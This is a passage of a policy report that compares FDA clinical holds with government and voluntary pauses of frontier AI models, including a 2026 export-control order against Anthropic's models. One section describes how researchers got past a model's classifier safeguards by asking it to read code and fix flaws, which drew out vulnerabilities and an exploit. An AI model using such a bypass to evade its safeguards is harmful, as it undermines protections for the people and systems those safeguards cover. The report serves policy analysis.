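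The case for lifting the hold drew on a second look at the original patients. The review *JAK Inhibition for the Treatment of Myelofibrosis* reports that researchers re-examined eight suspected cases of Wernicke's among 670 people who had taken fedratinib. They confirmed only one and thought two more likely. Another two were inconclusive, and the remaining three patients did not appear to have had the disorder.

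The details also cast some doubt on the drug's role. Both patients with likely Wernicke's recovered while still taking fedratinib, according to Healio (2018). In the two inconclusive cases, one patient had cancer that had spread to the brain, and the other developed symptoms while not taking the drug.

The FDA's reviewers were less reassured when they assessed the drug for approval in 2019. The company argued that Wernicke's was about as common in its trials as in the general population, but a neurologist at the agency counted seven valid cases. Five of those patients had clear signs of poor nutrition, such as vomiting or weight loss, which could explain the lack of thiamine. The evidence of poor nutrition was weak in the other two, so fedratinib itself might have interfered with the vitamin. A second reviewer, who knew of no cases among patients on the placebo, concluded that serious brain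 disorders had been disproportionately common among patients on fedratinib, whatever the exact diagnosis.

The FDA had therefore lifted the hold without an agreed explanation of the harm. It told Impact at the time that questions remained about the cases and how to reduce the risk. On 16 August 2019 the FDA approved fedratinib, with precautions that didn't depend on settling what had caused the harm. Doctors should make sure that a patient's thiamine is normal before treatment and check it again when necessary, according to *Fedratinib, a newly approved treatment for patients with myeloproliferative neoplasm-associated myelofibrosis*. The packaging carries the FDA's most prominent type of warning. The company also had to run a new trial in which at least 150 patients would take the drug for about six months, with three years of follow-up.

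The lower approved dose may have helped too. All seven patients in the FDA's count had received 500 mg a day. The agency approved 400 mg because the higher dose had shown no significant extra benefit. But the link to dose is uncertain, because reviewers found no clear relationship between the disorder and the amount of fedratinib in patients' blood.

These precautions make sense if poor nutrition caused the deficiency, and mostly also if the drug contributed to it. But a blood test might miss the problem if fedratinib stopped the body from using thiamine properly. Doctors still prescribe the drug with this risk in mind. *Management of splenomegaly in patients with myelofibrosis*, a 2026 review, describes fedratinib as an option for new patients and for those whom the main alternative has failed, but still calls Wernicke's a serious concern.

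Patients waited almost six years for the drug, though its main trial results changed little in that time. The evidence of benefit that the FDA relied on in 2019 came from two trials that were already running when it imposed the hold. Much of the wait followed from Sanofi's decision to stop developing the drug, and the hold rules don't let the FDA make a sponsor look for a solution.

### JCAR015: released on a mistaken theory

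Juno Therapeutics made JCAR015 by genetically engineering immune cells to attack leukaemia. Patients first had chemotherapy to prepare their bodies for the cells. After the 2014 hold, Juno moved to a Phase 2 trial called ROCKET, in adults whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment.

On 7 July 2016 the FDA put Juno's ROCKET trial on hold because two patients had died of brain swelling. Juno had recently added a second chemotherapy drug, fludarabine, to the preparatory treatment, and both patients had received it. Another patient had died of brain swelling earlier that year, although Juno said this death was not necessarily related to the treatment.

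Juno Therapeutics suspected fludarabine and proposed to continue with only the original chemotherapy drug, cyclophosphamide. The FDA asked for a revised protocol, a revised consent form for patients, a revised investigator brochure and a copy of Juno's presentation to the agency, according to The ASCO Post's *Juno Therapeutics to Resume JCAR015 Phase II ROCKET Trial*. Juno could prepare all of these without a new experiment. On 12 July, five days after the hold began, Juno announced that the FDA had lifted the hold.

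The theory was plausible, but there was little evidence for it. Juno had treated more than 20 patients, about a third of them with both fludarabine and cyclophosphamide and the rest with cyclophosphamide alone, according to BioCentury's *19-28z CAR T cells* (2016). If there were 21 patients, seven of whom received fludarabine, and the drug made no difference, two deaths would both fall among those seven about one time in ten. Three deaths would all fall among them about one time in 38, which is stronger evidence, but Juno itself had doubts about whether to count the third. Patients also weren't assigned to the two regimens at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

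Even good evidence against fludarabine would not have shown that JCAR015 was safe without it. On the same assumed numbers, 14 patients had received cyclophosphamide alone. Even if none of them had died of brain swelling, the true rate of such deaths could have been as high as 19%, at the conventional 95% confidence level. The trial was due to enrol up to 110 people.

There was also a case for acting quickly, because a long investigation could have led to deaths too. These patients had a deadly cancer that other treatments had failed to control, and early results for JCAR015 were encouraging.

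In November, two more patients developed brain swelling, this time without having received fludarabine. Juno stopped the trial on 23 November. By then one had died and doctors did not expect the other to survive, according to 1stOncology's *Juno Therapeutics Places JCAR015 Phase II ROCKET Trial on Clinical Hold* (2016). Juno described this second hold as voluntary, but KFF Health News' *After Patients’ Deaths, Company Pumps Brakes On Cutting Edge Cancer Treatment* attributes both 2016 holds to the FDA.

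The trial never restarted. On 1 March 2017 Juno's chief executive, Hans Bishop, told investors that the company was ending it, according to AJMC's *Juno's ROCKET Trial Evaluating CAR T Treatment in Leukemia Patients Shelved*. Five patients in all had died from brain swelling. Juno now blamed several factors, including the patients' earlier treatments and the treatment they received at the start of the trial, according to The Hospitalist. Fludarabine may still have made the swelling more likely, but removing the drug was not enough to prevent it.

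In July, the FDA could have replaced the full hold with a partial one that let Juno treat a few patients at a time, pausing after each group to watch for swelling. This might not have saved the first patient to fall ill on the revised treatment, but it could have reduced the number of people exposed before anyone knew whether the theory was right.

Sponsors and regulators were unsure of the cause in both cases. The precautions eventually taken with fedratinib were useful under more than one explanation. Juno announced only one change to treatment, removing fludarabine, which would make patients safe only if fludarabine was the main cause. An AI developer would be relying on its diagnosis in the same way if it blamed a model's dangerous behaviour on one set of training data, removed that data and asked to resume training.

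## How often are trials held, for how long, and do holds protect people?

The FDA lets most new drug trials begin on schedule. In fiscal 2013, its Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, which handles most medicines, received 1,410 initial INDs and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold during the 30-day review.

About half of those applications came from companies and half from academic and other researchers, and the two groups had similar hold rates. Applications for rare diseases had a higher hold rate than the rest (11.8% versus 8.3%), but only 25 of them were put on hold, so the difference could be due to chance.

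Sponsors now file more applications. The drug centre received 1,960 in 2025, according to FDA's *CDER DRUG AND NON-BIOSIMILAR BIOLOGIC IND RECEIPTS*. At the 2013 rate, FDA would have put about 174 of them on hold at first review, though the rate may have changed since.

Cancer drugs were put on hold at a similar rate. FDA staff found that 75 of 956 cancer products with INDs filed between 2014 and 2017, about 8%, had gone on hold, according to *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* (2024). Two thirds of the holds came before a Phase 1 trial had begun. Holds were most common for drugs not yet given to people and for sponsors with little trial experience.

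The biologics centre has imposed holds much more often. It held 26% of INDs in fiscal 2021 and 22% in fiscal 2022, but the rate fell to 13% in fiscal 2023 and 8.4% by the third quarter of fiscal 2024 (RAPS, *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER*, 2024). Many of its holds concern cell and gene therapies, which alter a patient's cells or genes, sometimes permanently. Of 585 new INDs for such therapies between 2021 and 2023, the FDA held 126, or about 22%, within 30 days (Outsourced Pharma, 2024).

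Plant-based drugs did no better, with about a quarter of the 739 botanical INDs that the FDA received through 2020 on hold or withdrawn at the end of their first review, according to *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management*. The drug centre's 9% is therefore a poor guide to how often a regulator would stop something unfamiliar. The early experience with gene therapy may be a better guide for AI training.

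### Why the totals disagree

The Wall Street Journal obtained agency-wide counts through a freedom-of-information request. The FDA imposed 747 holds in 2022, up from a yearly average of 664 from 2017 to 2021 and 557 from 2011 to 2016, according to *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?*. Between 2014 and 2021, holds rose by 66% and applications by 43%. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA takes wary approach on trials with cutting-edge drugs* says the 747 holds were imposed from 2021 through December 2022. A single year seems more likely, because 747 holds over two years would be a steep fall from the earlier averages, not the reported rise.

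Pink Sheet, a trade publication, made its own count and got a lower total. Its *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) reports that the drug centre imposed 380 holds in fiscal 2022 (259 full and 121 partial), its highest number in 12 years, and that the biologics centre imposed 115 in calendar 2022. The total of 495 is 252 below the Journal's figure, and the three-month difference between the fiscal and calendar years can't explain a gap that large. The Journal's figure may include repeat letters about the same trial, but we can't tell from the published numbers.

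Dividing these totals by the number of new applications also wouldn't give a hold rate, because the FDA holds trials already under way too. The drug centre's lowest annual total in those 12 years was 198. If both sets of figures count holds the same way, the 125 holds at first review in fiscal 2013 were at most 63% of that year's total, and the rest came later.

A better denominator for the total would be all the INDs the centre was working on, including old ones. There were 10,223 in fiscal 2013. If the FDA imposed about 200 holds that year, it stopped some or all of the work under roughly 2% of them.

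The cancer study counted products, but one product can have several INDs, and one IND can go on hold more than once. The figures are most useful for tracking a single centre over time, and even then a change may reflect different applications as much as stricter or more lenient reviewers.

### What reviewers objected to

Reviewers cited clinical problems in 67 of the 125 hold letters from fiscal 2013, product quality in 60 and animal toxicology in 39. They cited more than one of these in many letters.

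A "clinical" problem was usually a flaw in the trial's plan rather than harm the drug had already done to someone. In 62 of the 67 cases, the main fault was that the plan lacked adequate rules for choosing patients, recording and treating side effects, or deciding when to stop the drug. In the other five, researchers already knew of a specific danger from the drug or related drugs, and the plan did not address it.

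The most common quality problem was a missing certificate of analysis, the document that reports a batch's test results. Seven applications left out most or all of the manufacturing section. In most of the toxicology cases, the sponsor had done too few animal studies or had done them badly. In about a third, roughly 13, animals had shown harm that the FDA considered serious enough to prevent human dosing.

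Those 13 and the five with a known danger make 18 holds, about one in seven, that followed from a hazard someone had already observed. Some others involved impurities above accepted limits. But the FDA imposed most of the 125 because information or safeguards were missing.

Without test results, reviewers can't tell whether an injection is sterile or has the strength on its label, although many of these gaps look like paperwork and some were probably harmless. Product quality also remained a common reason for holds. Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues at the FDA identified 358 INDs that the drug centre held over quality-related safety issues between June 2016 and June 2021, about 72 a year.

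Someone who learns about holds from press releases would overestimate how often they follow an injury. Companies publicly disclosed 39 holds on cancer drugs from 2016 to 2021, and 29 of them concerned toxicity. Among 33 holds on cell and gene therapies that companies announced from 2020 to 2022, the most common trigger was a side effect or a patient's death. These samples include trials already under way, in which patients have had time to be harmed, and they leave out holds that companies did not disclose.

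### How long holds last

Within a year, the FDA had released 64 of the 125 applications held in fiscal 2013. The other 61 were still on hold, or their sponsors had withdrawn them. The FDA had released 19 of the 25 rare-disease applications, compared with 45 of the 100 others.

Among the 64 applications released within the year, the median time to release was 111 days, and the range was 32 to 341 days. Across all 125 applications, including those not released within the year, the median wait was that of the second-slowest of the 64. So a sponsor whose application had just gone on hold should probably have expected a wait much longer than 111 days and a nearly even chance of not starting within the year.

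Among the disclosed cancer holds, those over toxicity took a median of 74 days to resolve and those over manufacturing took 108. Holds on cell and gene therapies took longer. The FDA had lifted about 80% of the 33 announced cell and gene therapy holds by the end of the study, after an average of 6.2 months, although some lasted more than 19 months.

*Reducing The Number Of Clinical Holds On Cell And Gene Therapies* (Kweder and Hilscher, 2024) found that holds for manufacturing problems again lasted longest, at 8.4 months on average, compared with four to six months for side effects, protocol changes and missing animal data. Rewriting a protocol after a death, as Juno did, is usually quicker than fixing a production process. Sponsors probably spend most of a long hold preparing their responses.

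One of the 33 trials ended for safety reasons while still on hold, and three more resumed but closed soon afterwards. Others later succeeded. Bluebird Bio won approval for three gene therapies that had all been through holds.

### The complaint about delay

Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, told Pink Sheet that the agency may start asking questions on the 29th day of its review. After several rounds of questions, he said, the sponsor has submitted the equivalent of a small marketing application just to be allowed to do more tests, and some trials never come off hold. Critics also suspect that reviewers use holds to give themselves more time.

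In March 2023, Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House health subcommittee, and Anna Eshoo, its senior Democrat, took up the complaint in a letter to Peter Marks, then director of the biologics centre. They were concerned that his staff were holding cell and gene therapy trials over matters they could have settled by talking to the sponsor.

Marks blamed the growing number of trials, inexperienced sponsors and applications that lacked key information, but he conceded that his centre's workload was also a factor. If reviewers impose a hold because they have run out of time, the delay for patients has nothing to do with the drug. Kweder, a former senior FDA official, and Hilscher both work as consultants to drug companies. They similarly argue that overstretched reviewers may default to a hold when a conversation would have been enough.

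They also cite an estimate that cell and gene therapies account for 40% of all holds but only 2% of registered trials. Pink Sheet's counts imply a smaller share of holds, about 14% in 2022, which is still high for such a small field. CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) describes another analysis that found the same imbalance. New treatments with lasting effects may deserve more holds, so the imbalance doesn't prove that reviewers were unfair to these therapies.

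A long hold can put a small company out of business, because the company keeps paying investigators and trial sites while it has no new results to show investors. In the study of 33 holds, share prices fell afterwards and generally didn't return to their earlier level even after the FDA lifted the hold. A company that runs short of money may abandon the drug or others it was developing, and some sponsors take their early trials abroad. Patients who would have benefited from a delayed or abandoned drug never find out, so the harm from delay is about as hard to count as the harm that holds prevent.

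The biologics centre's revised procedure for holds took effect on 22 September 2023, according to Eglovitch's *CBER revises internal procedures for processing clinical holds, NDAs and BLAs* (2023). The centre also ran a pilot in 2023 and 2024 to reduce holds on gene therapies by dealing with problems earlier. Tull, Boehmer and colleagues evaluated the pilot in *CBER/OTP clinical hold pilot assessment for cellular and gene therapy INDs*. They concluded that it had succeeded, according to Inside Health Policy (2025).

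The pilot does not account for all of the decline. Holds on cell and gene therapies had already fallen from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022, before the pilot began. The evaluation also came from current and former FDA officials, including Nicole Verdun, who had led the agency's gene therapy work. RAPS reports that Christopher Joneckis, an official at the centre, attributed the falling hold rate to several things, including early meetings with sponsors, new procedures and better training for reviewers.

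Still, the decline makes the critics' case more plausible. The centre's hold rate fell by about two thirds in three years, and officials attribute this mostly to better communication. If they are right, sponsors could have fixed many of the earlier problems without a hold.

### Trials that stop without an FDA order

Sponsors stop many trials themselves, and they seldom cite safety as the reason. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues trained a language model to sort the explanations that sponsors give on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, and applied it to 28,561 trials that sponsors had withdrawn, suspended or ended early (*Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, 2024).

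Only 977 of these trials, about 3.4%, stopped because of safety or side effects. Another 7.6% stopped for reasons such as the drug not working. The most common explanation, at 37%, was that too few patients had enrolled. Since about 8% of all registered trials stop early, roughly one registered trial in 370 stopped early with safety as a stated reason.

The true figure may be higher. The software made some mistakes, and its classifications matched those of human readers less closely on new explanations than in its first tests. Sponsors may also leave reasons out of their explanations. Trials reported as stopped for lack of patients tended to have weaker genetic evidence behind them, which should not affect recruitment. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues suspect that some of these sponsors had lost confidence in the drug. A trial that paused for safety and then finished normally wouldn't be counted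 among the stopped trials.

Safety was a more common reason for holds in Phase 1 trials and in cancer trials. That fits the FDA's practice of examining a drug's first use in people most closely.

Many large trials have a data and safety monitoring board, a group of outside doctors and statisticians who review the results as they come in. In a blinded trial, the patients and their doctors don't know who is getting the drug, and the sponsor's staff usually don't either, but the board can see the results for each group. If patients on the drug are doing worse, the board can recommend changing or stopping the trial, and the sponsor decides what to do.

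In November 2023, Bayer ended a planned 18,000-person trial of a blood thinner after monitors called for a halt, according to BioPharma Dive's *Clinical Trials*. The drug wasn't working as well as Eliquis, an existing treatment. A registry might count this as a failure of effectiveness, but it was also a safety problem, because patients on a weaker blood thinner may have more clots.

Sponsors can also commit in advance to stopping a trial. In a presentation on cell and gene therapies for cancer, the FDA suggests writing stopping rules into the protocol. A trial would stop if a patient died within 30 days of treatment from anything other than the cancer getting worse, or if investigators attributed any death to the therapy. The sponsor might then revise the dose, the monitoring or the rules on who can take part. With such a rule, nobody has to argue after a death about whether it is serious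 enough to stop the trial.

A trial's monitoring board knows more than the FDA about how the trial is going from week to week, but the FDA can see confidential files from competing companies. Kweder and Hilscher tell sponsors that the agency's advice may draw on another company's experience, even though reviewers can't share the details. A reviewer might therefore recognise a danger that neither the sponsor nor its board could know about.

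### Do holds prevent injuries?

Researchers can't measure what a hold prevented because they can't observe what would have happened if the trial had gone ahead. Reviewers could be right to stop a trial that would have turned out harmless, because they had to judge the risk beforehand. The number of holds doesn't show how well they protect people either, since a strict agency or a careless industry would produce many of them.

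In October 2023 the FDA stopped new enrolment in trials of lacutamab, a lymphoma drug from Innate Pharma, after a patient died of a severe immune reaction. Patients who were benefiting could continue if they consented again. The FDA lifted the hold the following January, and Innate said that it and the FDA had concluded that the drug hadn't caused the death, according to *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?*. In hindsight the hold protected nobody from lacutamab, though the FDA could not have known that in October.

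In February 2024 the FDA put a hold on all studies of Gilead's drug magrolimab in two blood disorders, after trial results showed that patients taking it were more likely to die. Gilead announced at the same time that it was ending its Phase 3 leukaemia trial, and it gave up on the drug for blood cancers, so it might have stopped the remaining studies without an order. The FDA had also put a partial hold on magrolimab in January 2022 but lifted it that April, and patients went on taking the drug for almost two more years before a larger trial revealed the risk.

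A hold on one of Bluebird's gene therapies may have done more good. The FDA stopped its use in patients under 18 after one of them developed persistent anaemia. The cause was an inherited condition, and the trial resumed with a screening test for it. The test made future patients safer, although a careful sponsor might have found the cause without a hold.

The best evidence that holds protect people is indirect. In fiscal 2013 the FDA blocked human testing of about 13 drugs that had caused serious harm in animals, and it is unlikely that all of them would have proved safe. The threat of a hold probably also makes sponsors prepare more carefully. Better preparation would reduce the number of holds, as would sponsors fixing problems during the 30-day review.

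The FDA receives reports of serious side effects, so it could use the recent decline in holds at its biologics centre to study whether holds prevent injuries. If the extra holds of 2021 were preventing many injuries, injuries in newly started trials should have become more common as holds became rarer, unless applications also improved.

Outsiders would struggle to do so, because the FDA keeps INDs confidential and has no duty to announce a hold. Publicly traded companies usually tell their shareholders, but private companies and universities don't have to tell anyone. In 2017 Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy commissioner of the FDA, and colleagues proposed that the agency disclose every hold and summarise its reasons within 10 days of imposing or lifting one. Most of the process still takes place in private. The FDA recently began publishing its rejection letters for finished drugs, but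 it paused in April 2026 after a legal challenge from the industry, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026).

An agency that paused AI training runs would also have trouble proving that it had prevented any harm. It could at least publish each hold and its reasons from the start, and keep testing the held checkpoint to find out whether the suspected danger was real. The FDA can rarely run such tests, because finding out whether a drug is dangerous to people eventually requires giving it to people.

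## Has a frontier AI model ever been put on hold?

No government appears to have ordered a developer to stop or delay a training run, although one could have done so confidentially. Two events in 2026 partly resembled such an order. In June the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two finished models offline. In November Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training its next model without being ordered to.

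### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the answer when a request looks like dangerous hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

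A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable with the government before release and received its approval to deploy the model, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The administration had also told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the voluntary scheme in the executive order of 2 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

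Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable to identify flaws in software, essentially by asking it to read code and fix whatever was wrong. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been following Mythos because large US banks planned to use it.

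On Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. A source close to the company gave Fox Business a similar account but mentioned only Fable. Anthropic did not comply, and at 5:21 p.m. Washington time it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He imposed the order "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept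 its older models online.

### Two accounts of the warning

A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls. The official said the company brushed off the first calls and claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said the first call included no technical details.

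David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. People close to the company say it never refused to fix anything. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts.

Both sides could be partly right, since a company could well decline to pull a product within 90 minutes and still be willing to repair it. Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

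They also disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable, and the administration told Fox Business that it unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company replied that the technique had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than Fable. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models and described the test, while officials gave little technical detail about the danger. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the administration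 to lift the restrictions. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this particular bypass.

A worse jailbreak may still exist. Anthropic thinks someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order, at first online and then at the Commerce Department. About a week in, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that the administration would let Fable return once Anthropic had "fixed" the bypass. He thought this impossible, because a model that can repair insecure code must be able to find the flaws in it. He argued that the only real options were to stop blocking such requests or to remove much of Fable's ability to program.

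Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging, so Mowshowitz was partly right about the drawbacks. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, CAISI, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did think that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the bypass required an emergency order.

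On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Bove reports that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the risk of the models being diverted and that appropriate safeguards were in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Fable stayed under the original restrictions, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

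Restricting a model to organisations the government has vetted is itself a safeguard, which helps explain why the model with fewer safeguards returned first, even though the reported problem was with the other one. The FDA does something similar when it uses a partial hold to limit who can enter a trial.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, linked the decision to Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its word or if circumstances changed.

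Anthropic also published a more detailed list of commitments. It promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to notify them promptly of significant jailbreaks. It also promised to supply staff and computing power for joint research and to help develop a voluntary industry standard.

Most of these promises had little to do with the flaw that Amazon reported. In a clinical hold, reviewers are supposed to keep their other concerns separate from the problems the sponsor must fix to restart. Anthropic was negotiating over its future conduct while its best product was offline, which gave the government a good deal of leverage.

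### OpenAI's limited release

The government also intervened in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, this time before the public had access. At officials' request, OpenAI limited the model to vetted partners and delayed the full launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 26 June that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

The law firm Mayer Brown evidently describes the same release, without naming the company, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026). The developer had shown the government what its models could do and told it which partners were taking part. It called the restriction a "short-term step" while the two sides worked out a repeatable process for later releases.

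OpenAI accepted this as a request. A drug sponsor may likewise change its plans after an informal call from a reviewer, knowing the FDA can otherwise order a hold. The government had no comparable licensing power over AI releases, but two weeks earlier it had shown it was willing to use export law instead. OpenAI might have cooperated anyway.

### Export controls compared with a clinical hold

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It had never before used one to control access to an AI model.

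The letter cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about goods and technology that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. But Lutnick's order covered every foreign national, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented for controls on those grounds.

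It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. A user types a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

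The government's best reply may be that a foreign company can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Access would then amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a stretch. The regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic and thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face.

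Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

| | Clinical hold | June 2026 export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute and a regulation written for drug trials | Export law that Commerce had never applied to access to an AI model |
| Stated grounds | One or more from a published list, such as unreasonable risk or missing safety information | The risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models |
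| Notice | Reviewers normally try to resolve the problem first, but an order can take effect at once | A reported 90-minute demand, then an order with immediate effect |
| Written reasons | A brief explanation at once and a full one within 30 days | A letter citing the law and the general risk, without details of the bypass |
| Scope | Named studies, in whole or in part, with possible exceptions for current patients | Access to two models by all foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to cut off everyone |
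| Release test | The sponsor corrects the problems in the hold letter or otherwise satisfies the FDA | No public test at the start; Lutnick later accepted new safeguards and commitments |
| Clock | The FDA must answer a complete response within 30 days | "Until further notice"; the last controls ended after 18 days |
| Appeal | Reconsideration within the FDA, or a lawsuit | Negotiation with officials; a customer sued |

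Like this order, a clinical hold can come suddenly. The FDA can stop a trial by telephone, and in 1987 it refused to promise sponsors even 48 hours' notice. But the FDA has to explain a hold in writing, and the sponsor can then answer point by point. Anthropic complained on the first day that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass, and it had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order.

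The hold ended quickly by FDA standards. Among the INDs that the FDA put on hold at first review in fiscal 2013 and released within a year, the fastest release took 32 days. But Anthropic had daily meetings with officials and regular calls with a cabinet secretary, and a smaller developer might have waited much longer.

This order also came from a cabinet secretary, whereas a division director can impose a clinical hold. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

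This matters because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that the motive was political, but a published list of grounds would have let outsiders ask whether GPT-5.5 met them too.

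Existing users got no exception, whereas the FDA often lets patients who are benefiting stay on a drug. Those who lost access included organisations that relied on Mythos for cyber defence, some of them in allied countries. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

The order stopped the use of finished models but not training. Under the order, Anthropic's American staff could still train a successor, and the company trained its new classifier while the controls were in force. The order was closer to a drug recall than to a clinical hold, and Anthropic itself objected to "recalling a commercial model".

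Export controls could slow training indirectly. Rozenshtein notes that a control on a model's weights would apply to employees who handle them and are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, and these may include the researchers best able to fix a problem. The control would be a poor way to make training safer, because a developer with enough American staff could keep training, while others might lose the people who knew most about the model's faults.

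Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, told Axios that companies are in such a hurry to launch that any check just before release could be rushed. People could also misuse an unreleased model inside the company or leak it to an adversary. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not they were about to be released.

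### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's second pause of the year concerned training itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had decided that the next generation needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend.

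The delay was mainly to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. If the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

Delaying pretraining makes sense for the security work because thieves could steal a checkpoint before the run ends. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It is unclear from that count how many of the issues were serious or how many remain. The company had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

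Anthropic's training delay resembles a sponsor's own pause, like the one at MacroGenics before the FDA's partial hold. A company knows its product best, and it can pause early, on a suspicion that might not satisfy a regulator. Its investors may approve. Shares in Anthropic, which went public on 19 November, rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have contributed to the rise. Drug companies' shares, by contrast, have tended to fall after a hold.

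But Anthropic can also end its pause whenever it likes. It set the standard that its security and alignment must meet, will judge whether they meet it, and can change it if a competitor gets ahead. The research nonprofit METR has been assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices since an agreement in October, and could give a useful outside opinion. But its role would be closer to that of a trial's monitoring board, which advises the sponsor, than to that of the FDA, because Anthropic decides whether to start training. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk.

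Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham after such a public statement. The risk of exposure offers some protection, but a regulator with access to the company's computing records could check directly.

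### The 14-day wait and its critics

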